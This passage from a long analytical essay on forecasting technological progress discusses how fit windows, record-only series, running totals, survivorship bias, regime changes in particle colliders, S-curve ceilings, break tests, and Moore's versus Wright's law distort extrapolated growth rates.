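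Some conclusions hold under several measures. AI Impacts converted the points on one Livingston plot into particle energy, collision energy and the Lorentz factor, which describes how much a particle's speed slows its time and shortens its length. None of the three series had a sudden jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The growth rate depends much more on the choice of measure than this finding does.

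The estimate for telescopes also depends on the measure. Shiltsev used the number of galaxies in digital surveys and got C = 3.0 years. Ekers used the sensitivity of radio telescopes, which he says doubles every three years, so C = 4.3 years. But he also reports a 100,000-fold gain since 1940. Over the 69 years to his 2009 talk, that is a doubling every 4.2 years, so C = 6.0 years.

Galaxy counts should rise faster than sensitivity, even for the same telescopes. A telescope that is twice as sensitive can detect a given galaxy 1.41 times as far away, because light weakens with the square of distance, so it covers 2.8 times the volume. If galaxies were spread evenly through space, the number within reach would grow as sensitivity to the power 1.5, and C for the count would be two-thirds of C for sensitivity. Ekers's two figures would become 2.9 and 4.0 years, on either side of Shiltsev's 3.0.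 But the galaxy count also depends on how quickly a survey covers the sky, which digital cameras made about 100 times faster, so these figures don't show that optical and radio telescopes improved equally fast.

The result also depends on where the count starts. Shiltsev's series starts low because it leaves out galaxies from the older photographic surveys. If a digital catalogue grew from 10,000 galaxies to 40 million in 25 years, C would be 3.0. If photographic surveys had already found a million other galaxies, the combined total would have grown only 41-fold, and C would be 6.8.

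### Records and running totals

Many progress curves include only record performances. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* uses the record-breaking points across a whole domain to define its long-run rate, because the results of single products or companies can level off while the technology keeps improving. But a record can never fall, so a series of records hides bad years and can rise even when the underlying technology doesn't improve.

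Records can rise through luck alone. If the typical result in an annual contest never changes, but luck makes each year's best result vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural-log scale, the record after 20 years will on average be about 2.5 times the typical result. A line from the typical first-year result to that record would give C of about 20 years. Luck adds less and less to the record as the series gets longer, so it can't explain a large, sustained rise. Lienhard's line for drilled wells, based on the *Guinness Book of World Records*, rises about 41-fold in 121 years. The same amount of luck without any progress would produce an expected rise of less than fourfold.

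Running totals also rise even when the pace of discovery is constant. If a laboratory makes 100 discoveries a year for ten years, the total goes from 100 to 1,000. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of that total has C = 4.3 years and accounts for 91% of the variation. Shiltsev avoided this problem for exoplanets and protein structures by plotting the number of new results each year.

When growth is exponential, a running total eventually grows at the right rate, but fitting to it makes the estimated rate look far too certain. Ordinary fitting methods assume that the errors in different points are independent, but each total contains all the earlier errors. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) measured this effect with simulated epidemics in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*. They generated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and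 fitted the same model to the weekly cases and to the running total to estimate R₀, the average number of people infected by one case at the start of an outbreak.

Both kinds of data gave fairly accurate estimates of R₀ on average, but the 99% confidence intervals from running totals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. Running totals also made the fit look better than it was, because adding up the cases smooths out the noise.

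*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* finds a similar pattern across 16 estimates of R₀. The median confidence interval was about 85% narrower for models that used running totals than for those that did not. The models may have differed in other ways, so the simulations are stronger evidence about what narrowed the intervals.

### Moving one end of the window

Here is an invented technology that improves quickly, slips back for two years, then recovers.

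| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 20 | 30 | 38 | 34 | 30 | 36 | 48 | 60 | 76 | 88 | 100 |

It is now year 10, and a forecaster wants to predict performance in year 20. The next table shows how the forecast changes with the first year of the fit window. Each forecast starts from the latest value, 100, and applies ten years of growth at the estimated rate. One pair of columns estimates that rate from only the first and last values in the window, and the other from a regression line through all the values.

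| First year | C, endpoints | Forecast | C, regression | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 500 | 6.9 | 430 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 381 | 7.1 | 406 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 335 | 6.6 | 455 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 467 | 5.5 | 625 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 744 | 4.8 | 811 |

Moving the start from year 2, a high point, to year 4, a low point, more than doubles the endpoint forecast and raises the regression forecast by 78%. A forecaster could defend either date, by calling year 2 the start of the mature technology or year 4 the start of the current boom. If the forecaster chooses after seeing the results, the usual standard error for the chosen window doesn't account for the rejected windows.

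Shiltsev's two papers list constants (C) for the luminosity of the same eight colliders, and six of the pairs agree within the stated errors. For the SppS, a proton-antiproton collider at CERN, both papers give the years 1982–1990, but C is 3.3 ± 0.2 in the 2011 paper and 2.0 in the conference paper. Over eight years, these values mean 11-fold and 55-fold growth. The 2011 constants come from the best exponential fit, whereas Shiltsev calculated those in the conference paper from the rise in record luminosity over a chosen period, marked on each graph.

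Very short windows can be worse. In 2010, the Large Hadron Collider's first year of operation for physics, its luminosity doubled every two weeks, so C was about 0.06 years. By then its luminosity had reached 2% of the design value, and at that pace it would have reached the full value after only another 11 weeks of running. Shiltsev expected C to settle at around 2 years, because other colliders had also improved very quickly at first. Over 2010–2018, C was 1.74 years.

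The simplest remedy is to choose a rule for the data window before seeing the results and apply it to every technology. Farmer and Lafond did this with a window of five yearly changes, while Nagy and colleagues used all the data available before each forecast. Neither rule is always best, but both prevent the researcher from picking a convenient start date for each technology.

A rolling fit, which moves a window of fixed length through the data, shows whether the rate is stable. For the invented technology, the endpoints of successive four-year windows give C = 9.9 for years 0–4, 7.0 for years 3–7 and 5.4 for years 6–10. This could be acceleration or recovery from the slump, but the rate is clearly not constant. A forecaster can also report the results from every reasonable window, which here range from 335 to 811 for year 20. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting any one row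 of the table.

### Which technologies enter the list

Researchers can also select cases before they fit a line. Lienhard's rule against measures that engineers had no strong reason to improve also led him to ignore Starr and Rudman's curves for how much power various sources generate. Without an independent test of engineers' motivation, it is hard to find a case that could disprove his claim that technologies improve exponentially.

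The result also depends on where one technology is taken to end and another to begin. Lienhard treated electrical clocks as a new technology that replaced mechanical ones, but treated all particle accelerators as a single technology. According to Ekers, each type of accelerator improved exponentially until it reached a ceiling and a new type took over. If Lienhard had separated accelerators by type, as he did with clocks, he would have had several short series that flatten out.

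Later researchers used fewer exclusions and took whatever data they could find. Nagy and colleagues still required at least ten years of unbroken cost and production figures for a product that stayed comparable throughout, which excludes any technology that failed in less than ten years. They also note that annual production rarely fell significantly in their database, so it contains few industries in decline.

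When the study appeared, the economist William Nordhaus warned in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* that laws like Moore's work, almost by definition, only for technologies that survive. "History is written only about the victors," he said. Such laws are therefore a poor guide to very young technologies, many of which will fail.

A simple example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose new technologies improve by 5% a year on average, but luck in the first decade gives their measured rates a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If only those with above-average rates survive, the survivors' average rate is 9%. A researcher who studies the survivors would expect the next new technology to improve by 9% a year, when the true expectation is 5%. The survivors' average would also fall back to 5% once the luck ended.

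Whole fields of science can be missing from the data in the same way. The historian Derek de Solla Price argued that a field which reaches a ceiling may become chaotic, die out, or find a new technology and start growing again. Ekers draws on this to conclude, in what he calls a rather simplified way, that every active field must still be growing exponentially, because the others have died out. If so, a list of today's active fields, like Shiltsev's, would show exponential growth even if most fields eventually die out.

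Relying on famous cases also skews the answer. Chips are the standard example of technological progress, but *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* estimates that only 201 of 1,757 technology domains, or 11%, improve faster.

### What hindcasts leave uncorrected

Farmer and Lafond have a good reply to some of these criticisms. Their hindcasts test forecasts directly, so a line that merely fits the past well gains no advantage. They also forecast from every possible starting year, so they couldn't select the dates that gave the best results.

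Hindcasts can't correct for the choice of technologies, however. Even if Farmer and Lafond had kept the 13 technologies they dropped, each hindcast would still have needed a later value to compare with the forecast. If a product disappears from the market in year 8, its ten-year forecast can't be checked and drops out of the test, even though it was useless to anyone who had invested in the product. Repeating the analysis on random halves of the data, as Farmer and Lafond did, doesn't help, because both halves consist of survivors.

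The choice of measure also remains a problem. A hindcast can show that the price of a television is predictable, but televisions have improved so much that price doesn't capture much of their progress. Electricity has a clearer unit, the kilowatt-hour, but making it cleaner and safer raises its cost. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge both problems and expect that better data would make the forecasts more accurate. This is reasonable for random errors. Nagy and colleagues similarly hope that using many independent datasets makes any biases random rather than systematic. But survivorship bias has the same direction in every dataset, so adding more surviving technologies doesn't remove it.

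A fairer test would start with an old list of technologies, such as all those in a past government research programme. Researchers would follow every technology on the list and count as failures any that disappeared.

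## When the growth rate changes

A forecast can be badly wrong because the growth rate changes, even if the forecaster chose a sensible measure, a fair fit window and an unbiased list of technologies. A regime change is a lasting change in the growth rate or in the process that produces it. Particle colliders have had several regime changes, and their records are good enough to compare each extrapolation with what followed.

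### The first months of a collider

The Tevatron's luminosity, or rate of useful collisions, had a C of 0.7 years from 2001 to mid-2002, 2.0 years until 2007 and 8.6 years after that. Extending the first rate for five years would have given about 1,300-fold growth, while the second rate gives 12-fold. Extending the second rate from 2007 to 2011 would have given 7.4-fold growth instead of 1.6-fold. A forecaster could have foreseen the first change without fitting a curve, because the fast period ended when the machine regained the luminosity of its previous run.

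The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a better test because Shiltsev made a forecast for it. In autumn 2010, its luminosity was doubling every two weeks but still had to rise 49-fold to reach the design value. The natural logarithm of 49 is 3.9, so the time needed was 3.9 × C.

| Assumption | C (years) | Time from 2% to 100% | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two weeks | 0.055 | 11 weeks | January 2011 |
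| Shiltsev's expected rate | 2.0 | 7.8 years | August 2018 |
| Actual progress | 1.5 | 5.7 years | June 2016 |

CERN's *LHC performance reaches new highs* (2016) gives the actual date. Shiltsev thought the 2010 plot could give the impression that the machine would reach its design luminosity in mid-2011, later than a doubling every two weeks implies. Both of these dates are about five years too early, while the date from a C of 2 is two years too late.

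Shiltsev distrusted the early rate because of precedents such as the Tevatron. Its luminosity rose 12,000-fold in three months in early 1987, a C of 0.03 years, but still reached only about 1% of its design value. In effect, he set aside the LHC's own rate and used the average for established colliders. This made sense because starting up a machine is a different process from improving one that already works.

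However, the LHC's luminosity never grew steadily at C = 1.5. Its peak in the first run, which ended before a shutdown in 2013–14, was about 80% of the design value, according to *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020). That implies a C of about 0.6 years. The shutdown lasted two years, according to *Top-Quark Physics* (2017). Luminosity passed the design value in June 2016 and had doubled by October 2017, with C = 1.9. But *Performance of the CMS high-level trigger during LHC Run 2* (2024) reports a 2018 peak of only 2.1 times the design value.

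A C of 2 worked less well after that. Shiltsev calculated that going from 0.3 to 5 times the design luminosity might take six to nine years if C was 2 to 3. The LHC passed 0.3 times before 2013, but 5 times is the target of an upgrade that has only just begun. Operators switched the machine off on 29 June 2026, according to Nikhef's *CERN bids farewell to the LHC and enters Long Shutdown 3* (2026), and CMS, one of the LHC experiments, expects the next collisions in 2030. The increase will therefore take at least 17 years. Shiltsev had said that performance would level off while physicists ran out of ideas or prepared an upgrade, but his example did not allow time for this.

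Engineers who knew the machine made better forecasts. *High Energy Hadron Colliders* (2013) forecast that the LHC would reach its design luminosity during 2015, and put its "ultimate" luminosity at about twice that value. The first forecast was a year or less too early, and the second was almost exactly right. The plan was to reach the higher luminosity by putting about 50% more protons in each bunch, but *Modern and Future Colliders* (Shiltsev and Zimmermann, 2020) reports that most of the gain came from narrower beams and tighter focusing, with bunches close to their originally planned size.

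A design value isn't always a good estimate of a technology's limit. The Tevatron ended at 430 times its original design luminosity, so treating the design value as a limit would have produced a larger error than the worst extrapolation for 2002–2007.

### Collider energy after the early 1990s

Collision energy had a much longer record of steady growth. It rose tenfold per decade until the early 1990s, so C was 4.3 years (half that on the equivalent-beam-energy scale). Data from the years since then can be used to test the trend, because nobody could have used them to fit it.

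Shiltsev and Zimmermann list a maximum energy of 980 GeV per beam, or 1.96 TeV per collision, for the Tevatron, which began colliding beams in 1987. CERN Courier reports that the LHC reached 7 TeV in 2010 and 13.6 TeV in its third run, after a shutdown that ended in 2022.

| Year | Record collision energy | Tenfold per decade from 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1.96 TeV | 1.96 TeV |
| 2010 | 7 TeV | 390 TeV |
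| 2022 | 13.6 TeV | 6,200 TeV |

Energy grew 6.9-fold in 35 years, which gives C = 35/ln 6.9, or 18 years. Using Palmer and Gallardo's starting figure of 1.8 TeV for the Tevatron would give 17 years. The old trend would have passed 13.6 TeV in about 1995, and its value for 2022 was more than 450 times too high.

The new C of 18 years is no safer to extrapolate, because it is based on only two machines. The record barely moved for 23 years, more than tripled when the LHC opened, and then nearly doubled as operators raised the energy of the same machine. C also keeps rising until the record is broken. It is already 20 years if the window is extended to 2026, and it will be 22 if the upgraded LHC reaches its design energy of 14 TeV in 2030.

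*High energy particle colliders* traces the change to the early 1990s, when governments ended two projects: the 6 TeV UNK in Russia in 1991 and the 40 TeV Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in Texas in 1993. On the old trend, the record would have reached 6 TeV in 1992 and 40 TeV in 2000, so these machines could have supplied the trend's next two points. A cancellation doesn't always break a trend. The United States stopped building ISABELLE, a 400 GeV proton collider, in 1983, but the Tevatron exceeded ISABELLE's planned energy a few years later. Finishing the SSC would not have kept the record on trend for long, because by 2022 the trend required more than 150 times the SSC's energy.

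Electron colliders changed direction for another reason. The most powerful, LEP at CERN, reached 209 GeV in 2000. By then physicists were running "particle factories", which make very large numbers of specific particles at much lower energies. KEKB in Japan collided beams at about 11 GeV but had roughly 200 times LEP's luminosity. Physicists now wanted a different kind of performance, and a plot of energy shows that change as a decline.

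### One line through successive technologies

The energy trend lasted as long as it did because new technologies replaced old ones. In a ring, the maximum energy of a proton beam is

E = 0.3 · B · R

where E is in GeV, B is the strength of the bending magnets in teslas and R is the radius of the beam's path in metres. Ordinary magnets reach about 2 teslas. The Tevatron's superconducting magnets reached 4.5 and the LHC's were designed for 8.3. With ordinary magnets, the LHC would need a ring about 110 km around instead of 27 km.

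On a logarithmic scale, the larger ring accounts for about 70% of the gain in beam energy from the Tevatron to the LHC, and stronger magnets account for the rest. The circumference rose 4.2-fold and the magnetic field 1.8-fold. CERN happened to have a tunnel of that size already, built for LEP.

Suppose each type of machine has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, and a new type arrives every ten years. A line drawn through the best machines has C = 10/ln 10, or 4.3 years, even though every type eventually stops improving. The slope depends on the size of the steps and the time between them. If the next type arrives after 20 years instead of ten, C for that step doubles. If it never arrives, growth ends once the current type reaches its ceiling, even if the plot shows many earlier steps.

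The fitted line doesn't show whether a successor is on its way, but project approvals and proposals can. The LHC was approved in 1994 and began regular operation in 2010, so in the mid-1990s it was already clear that no machine would break the record soon. *On the Feasibility of Future Colliders* (Roser, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) was still comparing proposals for the LHC's successors. A forecaster can therefore rule out a large jump in energy in the next few years with far more confidence than any fitted line would allow.

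### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

If a technology has a ceiling, the natural hope is to see it coming. The logistic curve is the standard model, and it solves the equation

dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

where y is performance, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. Dividing by y shows that the growth rate at any moment is k(1 − y/L). At 5% of the ceiling, the technology is still growing at 95% of its initial rate. The table assumes that performance at first doubles every two years.

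| Share of ceiling | Growth rate compared with initial rate | Years since passing 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 25% | 75% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 8.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 14.8 |

Suppose two technologies start with this doubling time, and one is now at 5% of its ceiling and the other at 0.05%. Their average growth rates over the previous ten years were 0.342 and 0.347 per year. With ten yearly observations that scatter by 20%, the standard error of each fitted growth rate is about 0.022, more than four times the difference between them. Yet over the next 20 years, the first will grow 20-fold and the second almost 680-fold.

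More precise data would help estimate the ceiling only if the curve were logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an S-shaped curve that grows at a constant rate until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Before that point, the curve is the same whatever its ceiling, so even unlimited, error-free data from that period could not tell the possible ceilings apart. Fitting a logistic curve does give an estimate, but only by assuming that the growth rate falls in proportion to y from the start.

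A new product may spread in this way. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and sales to them may be poor evidence of whether everyone else will want it.

*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) compares logistic fits to data from different stages of growth. Data from only the early and middle stages left an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. The same data gave the best estimates of the growth rate and starting value, with less uncertainty than an equal amount of data spread over the whole curve. A good fit to early data is therefore almost no evidence that the curve predicts the ceiling correctly.

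Forecasters who fit S-curves also tend to expect the slowdown too soon. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic, each fit put the turning point close to the date of the forecast, until the real turning point arrived. They cite a July 2020 paper that forecast a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Forecasts of peak oil have also tended to be too early. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but production kept rising and forecasters kept moving the predicted peak later. The oil forecasts are weaker evidence about curve fitting because some used other methods.

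Even clear evidence of a slowdown doesn't prove that there is a ceiling. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) includes a model in which

dy/dt = r · y^p

Growth is exponential if p = 1 and slower if p is less than 1, but it never stops. With p = 0.9, the growth rate falls by 21% each time y rises tenfold, so after a 100-fold rise it is 63% of its initial value. A logistic curve's growth rate has fallen by the same proportion when the curve reaches 37% of its ceiling. From there, the logistic technology can improve by at most another factor of 2.7, while the technology with p = 0.9 has no limit.

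### Opposite forecasts from the same milestones

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis fits both kinds of curve to the history of the universe in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022). He uses 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, compiled from 13 sources. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumes that all the milestones are equally important. With importance set to 1, the added complexity is one divided by the gap in years, so a milestone followed by another 50 years later scores 0.02.

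He then fitted an exponential curve and a bell-shaped curve (the slope of a logistic curve) to the scores. Both curves fitted about equally well, except that the exponential was too high at the latest point. Turning the extrapolated scores back into gaps gives predicted dates for future milestones.

| Milestone | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
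| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential forecast is more extreme than its name suggests, because the horizontal axis shows each milestone's place in the sequence instead of its date. Each gap between milestones is less than half as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite time, and infinitely many milestones would have occurred by about 2022. In the logistic forecast, change slows almost immediately, and the last two milestones are nearly 250 years apart.

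Modis counted no new milestones in the two decades after his original study and concluded that the logistic forecast was right. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, 14 years later than the exponential forecast and ten years earlier than the logistic one. He has since fitted the logistic curve to a revised list of 14 human milestones and now expects the next in 2050–2052.

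The logistic forecast came closer, but one event is a weak test, especially when the forecaster also decides what counts as a milestone. The data also provide little evidence about which curve is right. Modis notes that the scores follow an exponential for most of the record and depart from it only in the last few centuries, so the logistic curve's ceiling depends on a handful of recent points. He has also suggested that the apparent acceleration could partly come from people remembering recent events better than distant ones, though he considers this unlikely for the very largest milestones.

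### Acceleration in information technology

Growth can also speed up, and the evidence for this is strongest in computing. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues studied storage, data transmission and calculation, measuring each with and without accounting for cost. Five of the six resulting series go back to the nineteenth century. They used only record performances and fitted a curve equivalent to dy/dt = r · y^p, allowing p to exceed 1.

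If p is greater than 1, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. With p = 1.1, it falls by 0.07 years each year, so a doubling time of two years would reach zero after 29 years and performance would become infinite. Since this can't happen, growth must stop following this pattern before then. In all six series p was significantly greater than 1, which rules out a simple exponential under this model. The dates at which performance would become infinite were too uncertain to be useful.

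Other accelerating curves fitted about as well. One was a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but performance never becomes infinite. Another joined two ordinary exponentials with different growth rates. This two-part curve beat the power curve in five of the six series on a score that penalises extra parameters, but the differences were too small for Nagy and colleagues to choose between them. The curves diverge widely when extended a few decades ahead.

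Lienhard claimed that each technology keeps its own rate of improvement and that newer technologies improve faster. If so, a record that passes from one technology to the next will accelerate even though no single technology does. This may explain the acceleration in the calculation series, which runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Further acceleration would then require a successor that improves faster than integrated circuits.

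### Testing for a break

A test for a break compares growth before and after a given date. If shocks accumulate, as in a random walk with drift, the growth rate is the average yearly change in log performance or cost, and the test statistic is

z = (μ₂ − μ₁) / (K · √(1/m₁ + 1/m₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average yearly changes before and after the date, m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of changes in each period, and K is the standard deviation of those changes. If the rate never changed and the analyst chose the date in advance, z would fall outside −2 to 2 about one time in 20.

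This test has little power on short series, so it usually misses real breaks. Suppose the price of solar modules had been falling at 0.10 a year and that rate halved. With K = 0.15 and ten years of data on each side of the break, the expected value of z is 0.75, and the test would detect the change about 12% of the time. The next table uses Farmer and Lafond's drifts and volatilities to show how much data the test would need to detect a halving 80% of the time.

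| Technology | Yearly changes available | Needed on each side of the break |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 37 | 15 |
| Hard disks | 19 | 19 |
| DNA sequencing | 12 | 61 |
| Solar modules | 33 | 141 |

Only transistors have enough data for a test to detect the break, and only if it comes near the middle of the series. If part of each shock carries over into the next year, as Farmer and Lafond assumed, the amount of data required nearly doubles, and even transistors have too little. So finding no break in a short series is very weak evidence that the growth rate is stable.

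The result also depends on how the analyst models the noise. If solar prices scattered around a fixed trend line instead, ten years on each side would be enough to detect the same halving more than 80% of the time. But if shocks accumulate, an analyst who assumes a fixed trend line will often mistake a run of bad shocks for a new growth rate. Nagy and colleagues reduced this risk by allowing errors in nearby years to be correlated.

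Choosing the break date after looking at the data makes a false alarm more likely. An analyst who sees a bend in the plot and tests for a break there has, in effect, tested every date and kept the strongest result. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower. For 30 yearly changes with at least five on each side of the break, it is roughly one in four. Reducing it to one in 20 would require a threshold for z closer to 3 than to 2.

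Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They therefore let the fitting procedure choose the break date in their two-part curve. The model is

log y = α + βt + γ(t − τ) + error

where the γ term applies only after the break date τ, so the growth rate changes from β to β + γ. The two-part curve fitted significantly better than a single exponential in all six series. An automatic search removes the analyst's personal preferences, but it is still a search. Counting τ as an extra parameter, as they did, corrects for only part of this, because τ has no true value if there was no break, and the usual formula for the test's false-alarm rate then doesn't apply. Their finding of acceleration doesn't depend on this test, since the power curve also beat the exponential without any break date.

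They also doubted that the two-part curve would forecast well, because fitting one change in a trend does not rule out another.

Simulation can correct for the effect of searching for a break. The analyst generates thousands of series with a constant growth rate and the same length and volatility as the real one, finds the most convincing break in each, and counts how many are at least as convincing as the real break. The analyst can also choose the date using information from outside the series. The cancellation of the SSC was publicly known in 1993, long before the lack of that collider could affect the energy record, so a forecaster could have named that year as a likely break and tested it on later data.

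## Why a fitted rate is not an explanation

The cancellation of the SSC was a warning that collider energies would fall behind their trend. To work out how much such news should change a forecast, forecasters need a causal model, which is an account of what produces progress that is supported by evidence other than the curve. Researchers have proposed several, which differ in how much of the growth they explain and how much they assume.

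### Shiltsev's steps

Shiltsev's explanation of exponential progress has three premises:

- Improvements come in steps.
- Each step multiplies performance by a similar factor, because teams set each goal as a percentage of what they have already achieved.
- Steps arrive at regular intervals.

If each step adds m per cent and one arrives every Δ years, growth is exponential with

C = Δ / ln(1 + m/100)

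The conclusion that growth is exponential does follow from the premises, but only because exponential growth means equal percentage gains in equal times. The premise that progress comes in steps adds little, since anyone can cut a smooth exponential curve into equal percentage steps. It is harder to explain why gains should stay the same size, and keep arriving on time, after engineers have used up the easy improvements. A team's percentage goal doesn't explain why the team meets it.

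The Tevatron's records provide some evidence beyond the fitted rate. About 30 improvements raised its luminosity 50-fold, each by between a few per cent and some 40%. A 40% gain is only 9% of the total on a logarithmic scale, so no single change produced most of the growth. *The Legacy of the Tevatron in the Area of Accelerator Science* (2013) adds that the changes involved every accelerator in the complex and every factor in the luminosity, and credits a willingness to pursue small improvements instead of "silver bullets". The average gain of 14% is weaker evidence. It equals the thirtieth root of 50, so Shiltsev probably calculated it from the overall rise, in which case 30 such gains would multiply to 50 by definition.

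The records don't support regular timing. The Tevatron's C rose from 0.7 years to 2.0 and then to 8.6. If every step had added 14%, the steps would have come about every five weeks at first, then every three months, then every 13 months. If they had come evenly, about every four months, each step during start-up would have had to add about 60%, more than the largest recorded gain.

Exponential growth doesn't require equal or regular steps, however. What matters is the product of two averages:

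1/C = (steps per year) × (average logarithmic gain per step)

A causal model would explain what determines each of them. Shiltsev suggests that C differs between colliders because of their beam physics, their reliability, and the team's ability and resources, but he doesn't measure any of these and compare it with C. *Electron Lenses, Tevatron and Selected Topics in Accelerators* (2019) gives a usual range for C of one to three years, depending on the type of accelerator, but four of the eight colliders in Shiltsev's table have values above three.

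Steps of a constant percentage can also produce a curve that isn't exponential. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give a simple example, first studied by the economist John Muth. A product has one part, whose cost c starts somewhere between 0 and 1. Engineers try new designs at random, each with a cost anywhere between 0 and 1, and keep a design only if it is cheaper. The chance that a new design is cheaper is c, and a successful one cuts the cost by half on average. The average change per try is therefore

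dc/dt ≈ −c × c/2 = −c²/2

where t counts tries. Each success still halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls. The exact average cost after t tries is 1/(1 + t), so it takes 9 tries to reach 0.1, 99 to reach 0.01 and 999 to reach 0.001. A team that makes 100 tries a year gets to 0.01 in the first year, then needs nine more years for the next tenfold reduction and 90 for the one after that. To keep costs falling exponentially, the number of tries per year would have to grow exponentially.

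### Time or production

This distinction between time and effort is also at the centre of the oldest argument about falling costs. In the general form of Moore's law, the cost y falls with time:

y = B · e^(−mt)

In Wright's law, it falls with cumulative production x, the total number of units ever made:

y = B · x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−w). The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed the law in 1936 for a given model of aeroplane made in a given plant. The usual interpretation is that people learn by doing, so cumulative production, or "experience", is used as a proxy for what they have learned.

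If Moore's law describes the cause, costs will fall however much people build, so a buyer may as well wait. Under Wright's law, costs fall because people build, so a government can speed up the fall by buying more.

Unfortunately, most data can't tell them apart. Sahal showed why in 1979. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = A · e^(gt). Then t = ln(x/A)/g, and substituting this into Moore's law gives

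y = B · e^(−(m/g) · ln(x/A)) = B · (x/A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g, so a technology that follows either law appears to follow both while its production grows exponentially.

For solar modules, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* estimates that cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year on a logarithmic scale, or 37% a year, and that w was 0.380, so the price fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. Multiplying 0.380 by 0.318 gives a price decline of 0.121 a year, the same as the estimate made directly from prices and dates.

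The laws diverge as soon as production growth changes. The next table applies these estimates to four possible futures for solar modules, starting from a price of 100.

| Production from now on | Moore, year 10 | Wright, year 10 | Moore, year 20 | Wright, year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative total keeps growing 37% a year | 30 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Cumulative total grows 89% a year | 30 | 9 | 9 | 0.8 |
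| Yearly output stays at today's level | 30 | 58 | 9 | 47 |
| Production ends | 30 | 100 | 9 | 100 |

When yearly output stops growing, cumulative production still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last. After 20 years, the price under Wright's law is more than five times the price under Moore's.

### Two comparisons of the forecasts

Nagy and colleagues tested both Sahal's result and the laws themselves. They estimated m, g and w separately for each of their 62 technologies, and the values of w clustered closely around m/g. The choice of law had little effect on their 37,745 hindcast errors, which varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's at long horizons. Goddard's law, which relates cost to yearly output and so represents economies of scale, did slightly worse at short horizons.

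Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula proposed by the economist William Nordhaus that includes both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they left it out of the main comparison. When two variables rise together, a fit can attribute nearly all the progress to either one, and a few more years of data can reverse the result. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the law based on time from the one based on production, because their database had too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially.

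*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the comparison on 51 products, this time checking the whole distribution of errors as well as their average size. Its version of Wright's law relates the change in cost each year to the change in cumulative production:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = ω(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + ηₜ

Here y and x are logarithms, ω = −w, and η is a random shock. The test gave Wright's law an advantage, because its forecasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster would not have known. Even so, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's.

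Adding up production smooths it. Yearly growth in magnesium output had a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with 0.21 for cumulative output. When cumulative output rises steadily, its effect on costs is hard to separate from the effect of time. Erratic production would make the two easier to separate, because it would show whether costs respond when cumulative output grows unusually fast or slowly.

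Some evidence counts against production being the only cause of progress. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* cites work by Funk and Magee, who found large improvements in technologies before commercial production began. It also cites a study by Magee and colleagues in which costs fell exponentially even in domains where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

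### Nordhaus's objection

Nordhaus argued that the usual way of estimating Wright's law exaggerates learning. His model, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, present it, has one equation for cost and one for demand:

- yearly change in log cost = −a − b × (growth of experience)
- yearly growth of demand = d − ε × (change in log cost)

Here a is progress that would happen anyway, b is the true effect of experience, d is growth in demand for reasons other than price, and ε is how strongly demand responds to price. If production meets demand and grows exponentially, experience grows at the same rate as demand. Solving the two equations and dividing the fall in cost by the growth of experience gives the exponent that an analyst would find by fitting Wright's law:

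w = (a + bd) / (d + aε)

This equals b only if a is zero or bε is 1. The model's growth rates make sense only if bε is less than 1, and in that case any outside progress makes w too large.

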